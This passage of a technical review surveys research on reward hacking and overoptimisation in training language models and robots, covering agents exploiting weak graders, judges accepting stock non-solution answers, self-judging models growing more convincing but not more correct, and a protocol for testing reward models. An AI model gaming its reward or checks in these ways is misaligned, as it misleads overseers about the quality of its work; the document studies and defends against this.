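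In other studies, increasing the agent's size made no difference to exploitation or reduced it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that exploitation of a weak grader grew at about the same rate in agents of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models exploited their reward less, but the exploitation rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better of the paper's rewards.

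The amount of reinforcement learning may matter more than model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents on tool-use tasks whose loopholes were not in a learned reward. DeepSeek-V3 exploited them in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected reported trends with scale for many risks and found mixed results for reward hacking and overoptimisation. Most of its comparisons cover only two to five sizes within one model family.

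A limit measured with one agent therefore can't be reliably converted into a limit for a stronger one, so the test has to be run again with the new agent. A larger agent may do better work, exploit the reward model's errors more quickly, or both, depending on which errors the reward model makes and how hard they are to reach.

### Why accuracy on fixed comparisons is not enough

Gao and colleagues compared proxies that differed only in size and data, and validation loss was a rough guide to their robustness. Developers usually choose among reward models that differ in many other ways. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined how well a benchmark guides that choice. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most from real users. In most of its tasks, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones.

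The study scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from the same language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the picked answers across seven other tests. The correlation is strong, but best-of-16 is light optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the original language model.

The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 17 of the reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse agents, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced agents of about the same quality. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced far worse agents. These reward models had a base model from a different lineage than the agent's, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary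 but not sufficient, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so their results show how good each agent became but not how soon it declined.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with results after training.

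Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold scorer on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained agents that reached a higher peak gold rating. Even within one training run, an earlier version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained agents better than a later version with 82.3%. The two groups of judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

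Part of the explanation is that optimisation draws disproportionately on a reward model's highest scores. With best-of-64, almost half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured how often the highest-scoring answers were correct for 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. One of these reward models gave its best results at n = 2. Three others made the results worse as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from, including a model with 340 billion parameters, which lowered correctness by 7.6 percentage points.

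Gui and colleagues found that a reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers on the task in question predicted harmful selection almost as well as their measure of the top of the range did, and the data could not show which was the better predictor. Accuracy is therefore more informative when a developer measures it on the agent's own outputs for the intended task than on a general benchmark.

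### Failures that an average hides

Even this can miss an important failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that use camera footage to score how well a robot followed an instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one, which the researchers call a wrong-object failure.

Training a robot's policy in simulation on scores from Robometer, a published reward model, raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training the same starting policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and hardly changed wrong-object failures. Trials with a physical robot confirmed the difference, with the original policy opening the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%,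 and those trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure by the original policy, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot got almost nowhere, which is easy to recognise. When the comparison is limited to wrong-object failures, the figure is 54%, barely better than chance. These made up about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the average.

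The rise follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. When optimisation is light, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. In the original policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Both types therefore became more common, and attempts that made no progress became less common.

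This calculation needs only the untrained policy's attempts, so it can serve as a warning before training. Luo and colleagues label the attempts by type, score them with the reward model and flag any type of failure that scores higher than the competing attempts. They predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, in seven of them before training. In a second task, stacking cubes, they predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. The share of wrong cubes stacked rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

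The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Its results also led the researchers to a repair. They re-rendered the camera images with all unnamed objects back in their original places, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. Wrong-object failures then stayed about level, whereas optimising more gently had only slowed their growth.

Gao and colleagues' curve would not have shown this problem, because the gold reward was task success, which was rising. A gold measure needs to record the kinds of failure as well as how often the agent succeeds.

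How much optimisation a reward model withstands also depends on how often the agent produces the responses it wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained agents on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Each judge sometimes accepted certain stock responses that contained no solution. The researchers multiplied the rate at which the starting agent produced each response by the rate at which the judge accepted it. A response that the agent writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time will earn about 1.5 rewards in a batch of 256. One that the agent writes 0.1% of the time will earn about 0.2, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

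Exploitation began in 12 of their main runs, and in all 12 the response with the highest product spread first. The response that the judge accepted most readily spread first in only six. The judge's general accuracy did not predict which responses the agent would exploit.

This method can miss rare failures when the sample is small. The small agent in these experiments originally produced the responses only 19 times in 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it to produce them. Even a failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 500. A check before training can warn about common failures, but finding rare ones takes actual optimisation.

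### A test protocol

A team could combine these methods as follows:

1. Choose the gold measure and the prompts. The measure should include the type of each failure, and it should not come from the same data as the reward model. Keep half of the prompts aside.
2. Examine the agent before training. Label several hundred of its outputs, score them with the reward model, and look for failure types that score above the outputs they compete with. For known tricks, multiply how often the agent uses each one by how often the reward model accepts it.
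3. Run best-of-n with increasing n, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and apply the gold measure to the selected outputs. If quality is still rising at the largest n, this guarantees nothing about larger ones, as Gui and colleagues prove.
4. Train a pilot agent with the intended optimiser, and deliberately go too far. Save checkpoints until the gold reward has clearly fallen or the budget runs out. Mix outputs from all checkpoints before judging them, so that the judges can't tell which are later.
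5. Plot gold reward against proxy reward and against training steps. Set a limit before the peak, and check it on the prompts kept aside.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the agent, the reward model, the optimiser or the type of prompt.

Step 3 takes little compute and no training, but it can't replace step 4, because best-of-n can only find exploits that the starting agent already writes. The pilot should use more than one random seed if the budget allows, since a single run may miss an exploit by chance.

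There must also be enough gold labels to detect a decline. Suppose people compare each checkpoint's answers with the original agent's on 400 prompts, and the win rate falls from 60% to 55%. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 prompts, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the same fall is fairly convincing.

### Errors in the gold scorer

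A weakness of this protocol is that the gold scorer also makes mistakes. One example from Gao and colleagues uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which got 0.55. The experiment counts this as an improvement by definition, because it measures only how far a proxy departs from another reward model and misses that model's own errors about what people want.

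The gold scorer of Raychev and colleagues agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Nobody measured its agreement with people on the trained agents' stories. In one of the settings with high gold ratings, 94% of the agent's stories began with the same line. A person who reads ten of these stories will notice the repetition, but the scorer can't detect it because it compares only two stories at a time. The researchers also used a different language model to compare the best agents trained with the two kinds of judge in two settings. In 42 of 80 cases, it preferred the agent that the gold scorer favoured, which is too close to half to confirm the result.

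Using several strong models as the gold scorer reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but the models can share a blind spot or be asked a faulty question. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models and call the panel a stronger reference, "not ground truth". Strong judges preferred the trained agent when they graded with a written list of criteria, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without the list.

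People should therefore read a random sample of outputs from each checkpoint, and also the outputs on which the reward model and the gold scorer disagree most. The random sample can expose errors that both scorers make, which don't show up as disagreements. For work that hurried readers can't judge well, some prompts should have answers that the team can verify independently.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest gold score favours checkpoints that the gold scorer happens to overrate. With 50 checkpoints, this bias is small compared with the effect of training, but it grows if the team reuses the same gold scorer to choose settings over many runs. Evaluating the final candidate once with fresh human judgements avoids this.

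## The case for keeping the reward model separate

The test protocol above compares two components, an agent that produces outputs and a reward model that scores them. Leike and colleagues argue that developers should build systems this way, with the reward model learning what the user wants and the agent learning how to achieve it. Developers could instead train the agent directly on human feedback, without a reward model.

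### The assumptions and the cost

The proposal assumes that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Reviewing a research paper, for example, takes much less work than doing the research. If both assumptions hold, people can train agents to do tasks that they couldn't do themselves. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard as working out the answer. Asking for an explanation as well usually solves this, because an explanation is easier to check than to write.

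Some results are too long or too technical for an unaided person to judge. For these, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate them. Someone judging a fantasy novel might use one agent's summary of the plot and another's notes on how the characters develop. It is an open question whether the helpers' small errors would grow into larger ones in the agents trained with their help.

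A drawback of keeping the reward model separate is that training rewards the agent for fooling it, and its errors persist unless someone updates it. Leike and colleagues call this possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. They point out that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, because a function can reward only that behaviour. But a network may be unable to represent that function, or may need more feedback to learn it than is practical to collect.

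### Feedback on a small share of the agent's behaviour

A separate reward model saves human time because it can score behaviour that nobody has looked at. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games for 50 million steps each. Their largest labelling budget was 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips, or about 0.7% of the agent's experience. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score compared the clips instead of a human. Agents that started from expert demonstrations needed about 1,000 comparisons to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

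The reward model reduces raters' work by scoring behavior that no rater checks, but the agent can exploit an error in those scores without any rater seeing it.

### Judging results instead of actions

A Go player who wins may not know which moves won the game. With a reward model, the user only has to judge the result, and the agent learns through reinforcement learning which actions led to it. Some other methods ask the user to reward each action as it happens. The user must then know which actions will lead to good results later, and the agent is unlikely to find strategies that the user doesn't understand.

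This benefit depends on raters judging results. Ibarz and colleagues told their human raters to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but each clip lasted just 1.7 seconds, and the raters tended to choose clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Their labels produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In three of the nine games, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on simulated labels. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a reward model learns to reward a step towards the goal as though it were the goal.

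### Replacing the agent

If the reward model is a separate component, developers can in principle keep it and replace the agent with a better one. The method works with more than one learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used a very different one from Christiano and colleagues, with comparable success.

The trained reward model carries over less well to a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than the original, although its reward model was fully trained from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because the agent found loopholes that dramatically raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. The original agents had trained alongside a reward model that kept receiving new labels, so raters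 could mark down an exploit once it became common.

A developer with a new agent can therefore reuse the labels and, as Malik and colleagues advise, the training recipe, but needs to test the finished reward model again before reusing it.

### Finding the component that failed

When a system behaves badly, separation lets a developer ask whether the reward model asked for the wrong thing or the agent failed to deliver the right thing. Comparing the proxy reward with the gold reward gives four cases:

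| | Gold reward high | Gold reward low |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward high | Training has worked. Repair nothing, but check each type of failure separately. | The reward model overrates bad work. Repair the reward model or its labels. |
| Proxy reward low | The reward model underrates good work. Repair it before training further. | The agent has not found work that the reward model rates highly. Repair the agent's training first. |

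Since the scores have no natural zero, "high" and "low" need reference points. A developer can use the average score of the reference policy's outputs and the average score of outputs known to be good, such as summaries by careful writers.

The overoptimised summary about the broken fridge belongs in the top right cell. To find out why the reward model overrates such outputs, the developer can ask the original raters to judge some of them. If the raters dislike them, the reward model has generalised badly and needs labels on this kind of output. If the raters like them too, fitting the reward model more closely to their judgements won't help, and the developer has to change the raters' instructions, the time they get or their expertise. Ibarz and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in Montezuma's Revenge, where human raters penalised the character's death even though the game's score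 did not.

The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues undervalued edits that shortened a text, so a short, accurate summary could fall in the bottom left cell. Further training would make the agent less likely to write such summaries.

In the bottom right cell, the agent's exploration, learning rate or training time may be at fault. Leike and colleagues call the difference between the reward model and what the agent seems to be optimising the "reward-result gap". Even a perfect reward model may not close this gap. Before changing the agent's training, the developer should use the reward model to score some outputs known to be good. If it rates them highly, the agent has failed to find them. If it rates them poorly, the reward model needs repair as well.

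The agent and the reward model can fail together, and one can cause the other to fail. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long and precise exploration. An agent that explores badly also produces clips with little variety, so a rater can teach the reward model very little from them. Expert demonstrations helped with both problems.

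The table also works only if the averages reflect the failures that matter. Luo and colleagues' robot would land in the top left cell because its success rate rose, even though it opened the wrong drawer more often.

### Testing a scorer and understanding it

A reward model is easier to test than an agent. Lambert notes in *Why reward models are key for alignment* (Interconnects, early 2024) that a reward model usually needs no prompt and returns a single number for any text. A tester can write two versions of an answer that differ only in one respect, such as political viewpoint, and see which scores higher. Running the same test on an agent means generating many answers and interpreting them.

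Leike and colleagues go further and expect the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than the agent, provided that judging is easier than producing. An example from Lambert gives reason to doubt this. He fed a published reward model a sentence one word at a time. "I love to" scored 2.17, "I love to walk" scored −0.39, and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.31. The unfinished question "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.38, while the complete question scored 1.30. Lambert could not explain the pattern. Reward models learn from complete answers, so erratic scores for fragments are not surprising. Lambert also expected the large companies to have better models. But an agent in training can also produce unusual text, which the reward model will score too.

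A reward model can pass a test and still be unsafe to optimise. In the game Hero, the learned reward tracked the score closely on the original agent's play, but a new agent still exploited the frozen reward model. A separate scorer is easier to test than an agent, but there is only weak evidence that it is easier to understand. It is usually a language model of similar design with a different final layer, so its internals are just as hard to understand.

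### Why two stages can beat one

Training a reward model first looks statistically wasteful, because the agent learns from a network's summary of the human comparisons instead of the comparisons themselves. By the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, that summary can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did. The outputs that the agent samples during training add no information about those preferences, because the reward model labels them.

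Two-stage training still tends to produce better agents than training the agent directly on the comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

Under ideal conditions, training a policy against a separate reward model and training it directly on preference data provably lead to the same policy. Suppose labellers choose output A over output B three times out of four. A reward model fits this by scoring A higher by log 3, or about 1.1 points. If the training objective adds a bonus for varied output, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(score), so it writes A 75% of the time. Direct training uses the logarithm of an output's probability as its score. Fitting the same preferences therefore makes those logarithms differ by 1.1, so the policy again writes A 75%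 of the time. The proof requires perfect optimisation and reward models and policies that can represent the same set of scores.

The experiments came close to these conditions and gave a different result. Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit summarisation data and gave both routes the same starting model, comparisons, loss function and settings. In the two-stage route, the agent wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for training. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred the agent's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three runs:

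| Training | 1.4-billion-parameter agent | 2.8-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Two-stage | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Direct, then two-stage | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Two-stage training did about six points better than one direct pass at both agent sizes, with the same number of update steps. For the smaller agent, a reward model trained on the same comparisons could still improve a policy that had already learned from them directly.

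### Six explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap. One is that the agent's own samples are valuable in themselves, but Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model labels these samples, which adds no new human data. Another is that direct methods are worse at keeping the agent near the reference policy. This probably contributes, but earlier studies had added a KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap.

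Experiments gave little support to two further explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts raised the win rate by only about half a point, though more samples should help if they simply make the optimisation easier. Adding a two-stage round after direct training still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% on a narrow dataset, which contained only the reference policy's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Such a dataset should shrink the gap if reward models have an advantage because they can learn from more varied data.

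The fifth explanation is that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs. That could explain why they were better at choosing among many samples than scores derived from a policy's probabilities, but it can't explain why they also predicted people's choices better on ordinary held-out comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues favour the sixth explanation, which builds on the idea that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If a simple rule can tell good summaries from bad ones, the reward model can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to choose only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, which excludes most policies, whereas direct training has to choose among all policies using the same comparisons.

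If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is no simpler than producing, and two experiments support this. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, direct training reached 21.9% and an added two-stage round reached 23.2%. The other experiment scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a hidden reference summary in order. An accurate scorer would have to infer that summary, and an agent that could infer it could output it directly. Direct training scored 0.354, and the two-stage round lowered this to 0.352.

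The researchers also found that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter agent almost as well as a reward model of the agent's size. They take this to suggest that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. But they tested only up to best-of-25, and in the results of Gao and colleagues the reward model's size mattered mainly under heavier optimisation. A small reward model may therefore be good enough to improve an agent and still be easy to exploit under heavier optimisation.

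### A challenge to the favoured explanation

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that separate reward models are often more accurate than implicit ones, but dispute a common explanation. An implicit reward model scores an output by how much more likely training has made it, measured as β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The disputed explanation is that the same model both produces and judges outputs, so it might seem to need to learn to produce good outputs, the harder skill, in order to judge them.

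Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to generate correct answers reliably. It can score every correct answer at least δ points above every incorrect one without the probability of a correct answer growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ and β both at 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could rank all answers correctly and still find a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

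One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. They are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit model told valid trips from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the separate reward model's 98.0%, but it never produced a valid trip.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how much each model depends on exact wording. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, whereas an implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of the specific tokens. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of its alternatives, including synonyms. After training on a few fixed phrases of agreement and disagreement, separate reward models ranked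 paraphrases of them perfectly, while implicit models got about 2% right.

In more realistic tests with six language models, separate reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers. When models trained on general chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones did as well or better.

The theorem shows that an implicit model can judge responses without learning to generate them, but not that ordinary training on limited data will produce such a model. Razin and colleagues also measured how accurately reward models judge responses, whereas Swamy and colleagues measured the quality of trained agents. Sensitivity to wording might explain the two-word result, since two words leave little room for paraphrase, but this is conjecture.

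Sensitivity to wording matters for exploitation because an agent changes its wording throughout training. A scorer that responds to particular words should be easier to fool, which favours a separate reward model as long as the agent stays on familiar kinds of task. The results on mathematics and code give no reason to expect the same advantage on unfamiliar kinds.

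## Designs that merge judging and acting

An integrated agent learns what people want and acts on it within a single system. Its training has no separate reward model to exploit, but the agent still learns from imperfect evidence, so errors arise elsewhere. In direct preference optimisation they end up in the policy, and when a model judges its own answers they appear in its judgments. In an assistance game they come from assumptions about how people behave and what they are likely to want.

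### How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of outputs without a scoring network in between. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derive the method from the policy that maximises the usual KL-penalised objective:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

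where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Putting this reward into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss for a winner w and a loser l:

−log σ(β · log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))).

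Training lowers this loss by changing the policy itself, with no reinforcement learning and no need for the policy to generate text. The term β · log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward that Razin and colleagues compared with separate reward models.

The coefficient β sets how far the policy has to move from the reference policy to fit a given preference. In the earlier example, labellers chose A over B three times out of four, a lead of log 3. To fit this with β = 0.5, the ratio of A's probability to B's has to grow by a factor of 3², or 9, from its value in the reference policy. With β = 0.1, it has to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

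Most datasets, however, contain only one label for each pair. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between winner and loser widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Two related methods set a target for the gap. IPO penalises the squared difference between the gap and 1, and SLiC applies no penalty once the gap reaches 1.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues trained summarisers with all three methods on the Reddit data, using language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. Their gold measure was the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-written one. These methods have no separate proxy reward to track, so the researchers plotted the win rate against KL divergence.

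The win rate rose and then fell with all three methods. Policies with a loose constraint did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. The decline began before they had seen the whole dataset once, so repeated passes over the same comparisons can't explain it. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described the win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fit about as well.

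The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and declined almost immediately. The largest held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the experiments in which stronger agents exploited a fixed reward model sooner, because with DPO a larger network makes both the agent stronger and its implicit reward more accurate.

DPO's own statistics did not show when to stop training. With DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. With IPO, the correlation was weak and came entirely from the difference between model sizes. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent the decline. A developer who uses DPO therefore needs a gold measure and saved checkpoints just as much as one who trains a separate reward model.

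Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to comparisons that don't fully determine how likely the policy should make each answer. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible answers. Two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better, and nobody has compared the third with anything. If the reference policy makes the first two equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%, even if the third answer is nonsense.

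They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data and made the two compared sequences less likely. In two-stage training, the agent would have sampled the new sequences and the reward model would have scored them, leaving a record for a developer to check. A DPO training run need not produce any samples. The result resembles exploitation because probability moves to outputs whose quality nobody has assessed, but the agent isn't searching for errors in a scorer.

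Label quality still matters. DPO can learn from comparisons made by people, another model or the agent itself, and the agent's own labels introduce a different problem.

### Models that judge their own answers

A model that labels its own outputs saves the cost of human raters, but it writes and judges with the same parameters, so the same mistakes can affect both. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and then accept it. Some methods reward a model when its sampled answers agree. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40%, this reward pushes it towards always giving the wrong one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

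A model that judges a finished answer may also rate how plausible it looks without working out whether it is correct, an error that does not come from a gap in the model's knowledge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such verdicts. In each of two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to audit the results, and kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first.

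On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy did not grow. The inflation therefore came from the model's own labels, not from DPO.

Training changed the writer and the judge together, so a higher acceptance rate could just mean that the judge had become more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers it accepted were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

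Other judges also accepted wrong answers more often. The table shows the share that each one accepted in one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The effect was weakest for Llama, which suggests that some of the learned errors were specific to the Qwen models. But Llama was still of little use as a check afterwards, because it accepted only 65% of the correct answers.

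Requiring all three judges to agree did not solve the problem. Even if their errors had been independent, they would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, so the main cause was how often each judge erred. Correlation between their errors added only a little. When Zhou used the joint verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a larger Qwen judge not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

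Best-of-n selection produced a similar gap without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one it judged best. The gap between its acceptance rate and the rate at which programs passed their tests grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with 16. The pass rate rose from 27% to 29%.

The mathematics judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging. Telling it to recompute the answer, without requiring it to commit to one first, had left that rate at 72%. A judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails to solve those problems.

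This remedy depended on the model solving far more problems as a judge (about 93%) than as a writer (about 20%). The difference arose because Zhou had stopped the writer from reasoning. On the coding problems, committing to an answer first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 percentage points but made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Open-ended work such as an essay has no single answer to match.

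The gap between acceptance and accuracy also can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models in the mathematics experiments were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. Acceptance was not inflated on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly. Elsewhere, a Gemma model trained on its own verdicts showed inflation in only three of five runs. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are also where it has the most to learn.

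### Treating the goal as hidden

Assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, put the person inside the problem that the agent has to solve. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows the goal, θ. The assistant chooses its actions to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)].

Here sₜ is the state at time t, hₜ is the person's action, aₜ is the assistant's action, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The assistant must infer θ from the person's actions. In the theory, it gains nothing by misleading the person, because its reward depends on θ and not on the person's approval.

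*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares a design that merges judging and acting with one that learns the reward in one module and acts on it in another. Rohin Shah, its first author, explains the difference on the podcast TalkRL with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie.

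In the paper's formal version of reward learning, the robot first communicates with Alice to estimate her reward, then acts on the estimate without asking anything more. It therefore can't make the pie crust first and ask her about the filling later. Suppose Alice is an hour away, the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking take another. The assistive robot makes the crust while she travels, asks about the filling when she gets home, and has the right pie ready an hour later. If the reward-learning robot waits to ask her, it can't start the crust until she arrives, so the pie is ready two hours after she gets home. If it starts at once by guessing, it has only a one-in-three chance of choosing the right filling.

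Joining the two functions also lets the robot choose questions whose answers it expects to use. A household robot that only tries to learn the reward might ask when you like to eat, what colour you would paint your house and where you would hide if aliens landed, because each answer gives it information about your preferences. An assistive robot would skip the question about aliens because it doesn't expect to need the answer. It can also learn from people's behaviour while it helps them. For example, if it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

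Shah distinguishes between how developers train a system and how the trained system behaves. Developers could train an assistive agent with ordinary human feedback, for example by having raters reward whole conversations in which the agent asks a useful question at the right time. The argument is therefore against agents that fix their estimate of the goal before they act. It does not show that a separate reward model is a bad way to train an assistive agent. The paper also compares agents that solve their problem perfectly, and leaves open how to build them.

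### An assistance game in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Each block correctly placed or removed adds one point, and each mistake subtracts one. The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated person and tested it on houses it had not seen.

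The first assistant trained with PPO built 0% of the goal, and the best of several modified versions built 7.2%. The simulated person's actions also affected the shared reward, so it was hard to separate out the effect of the assistant's own actions. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

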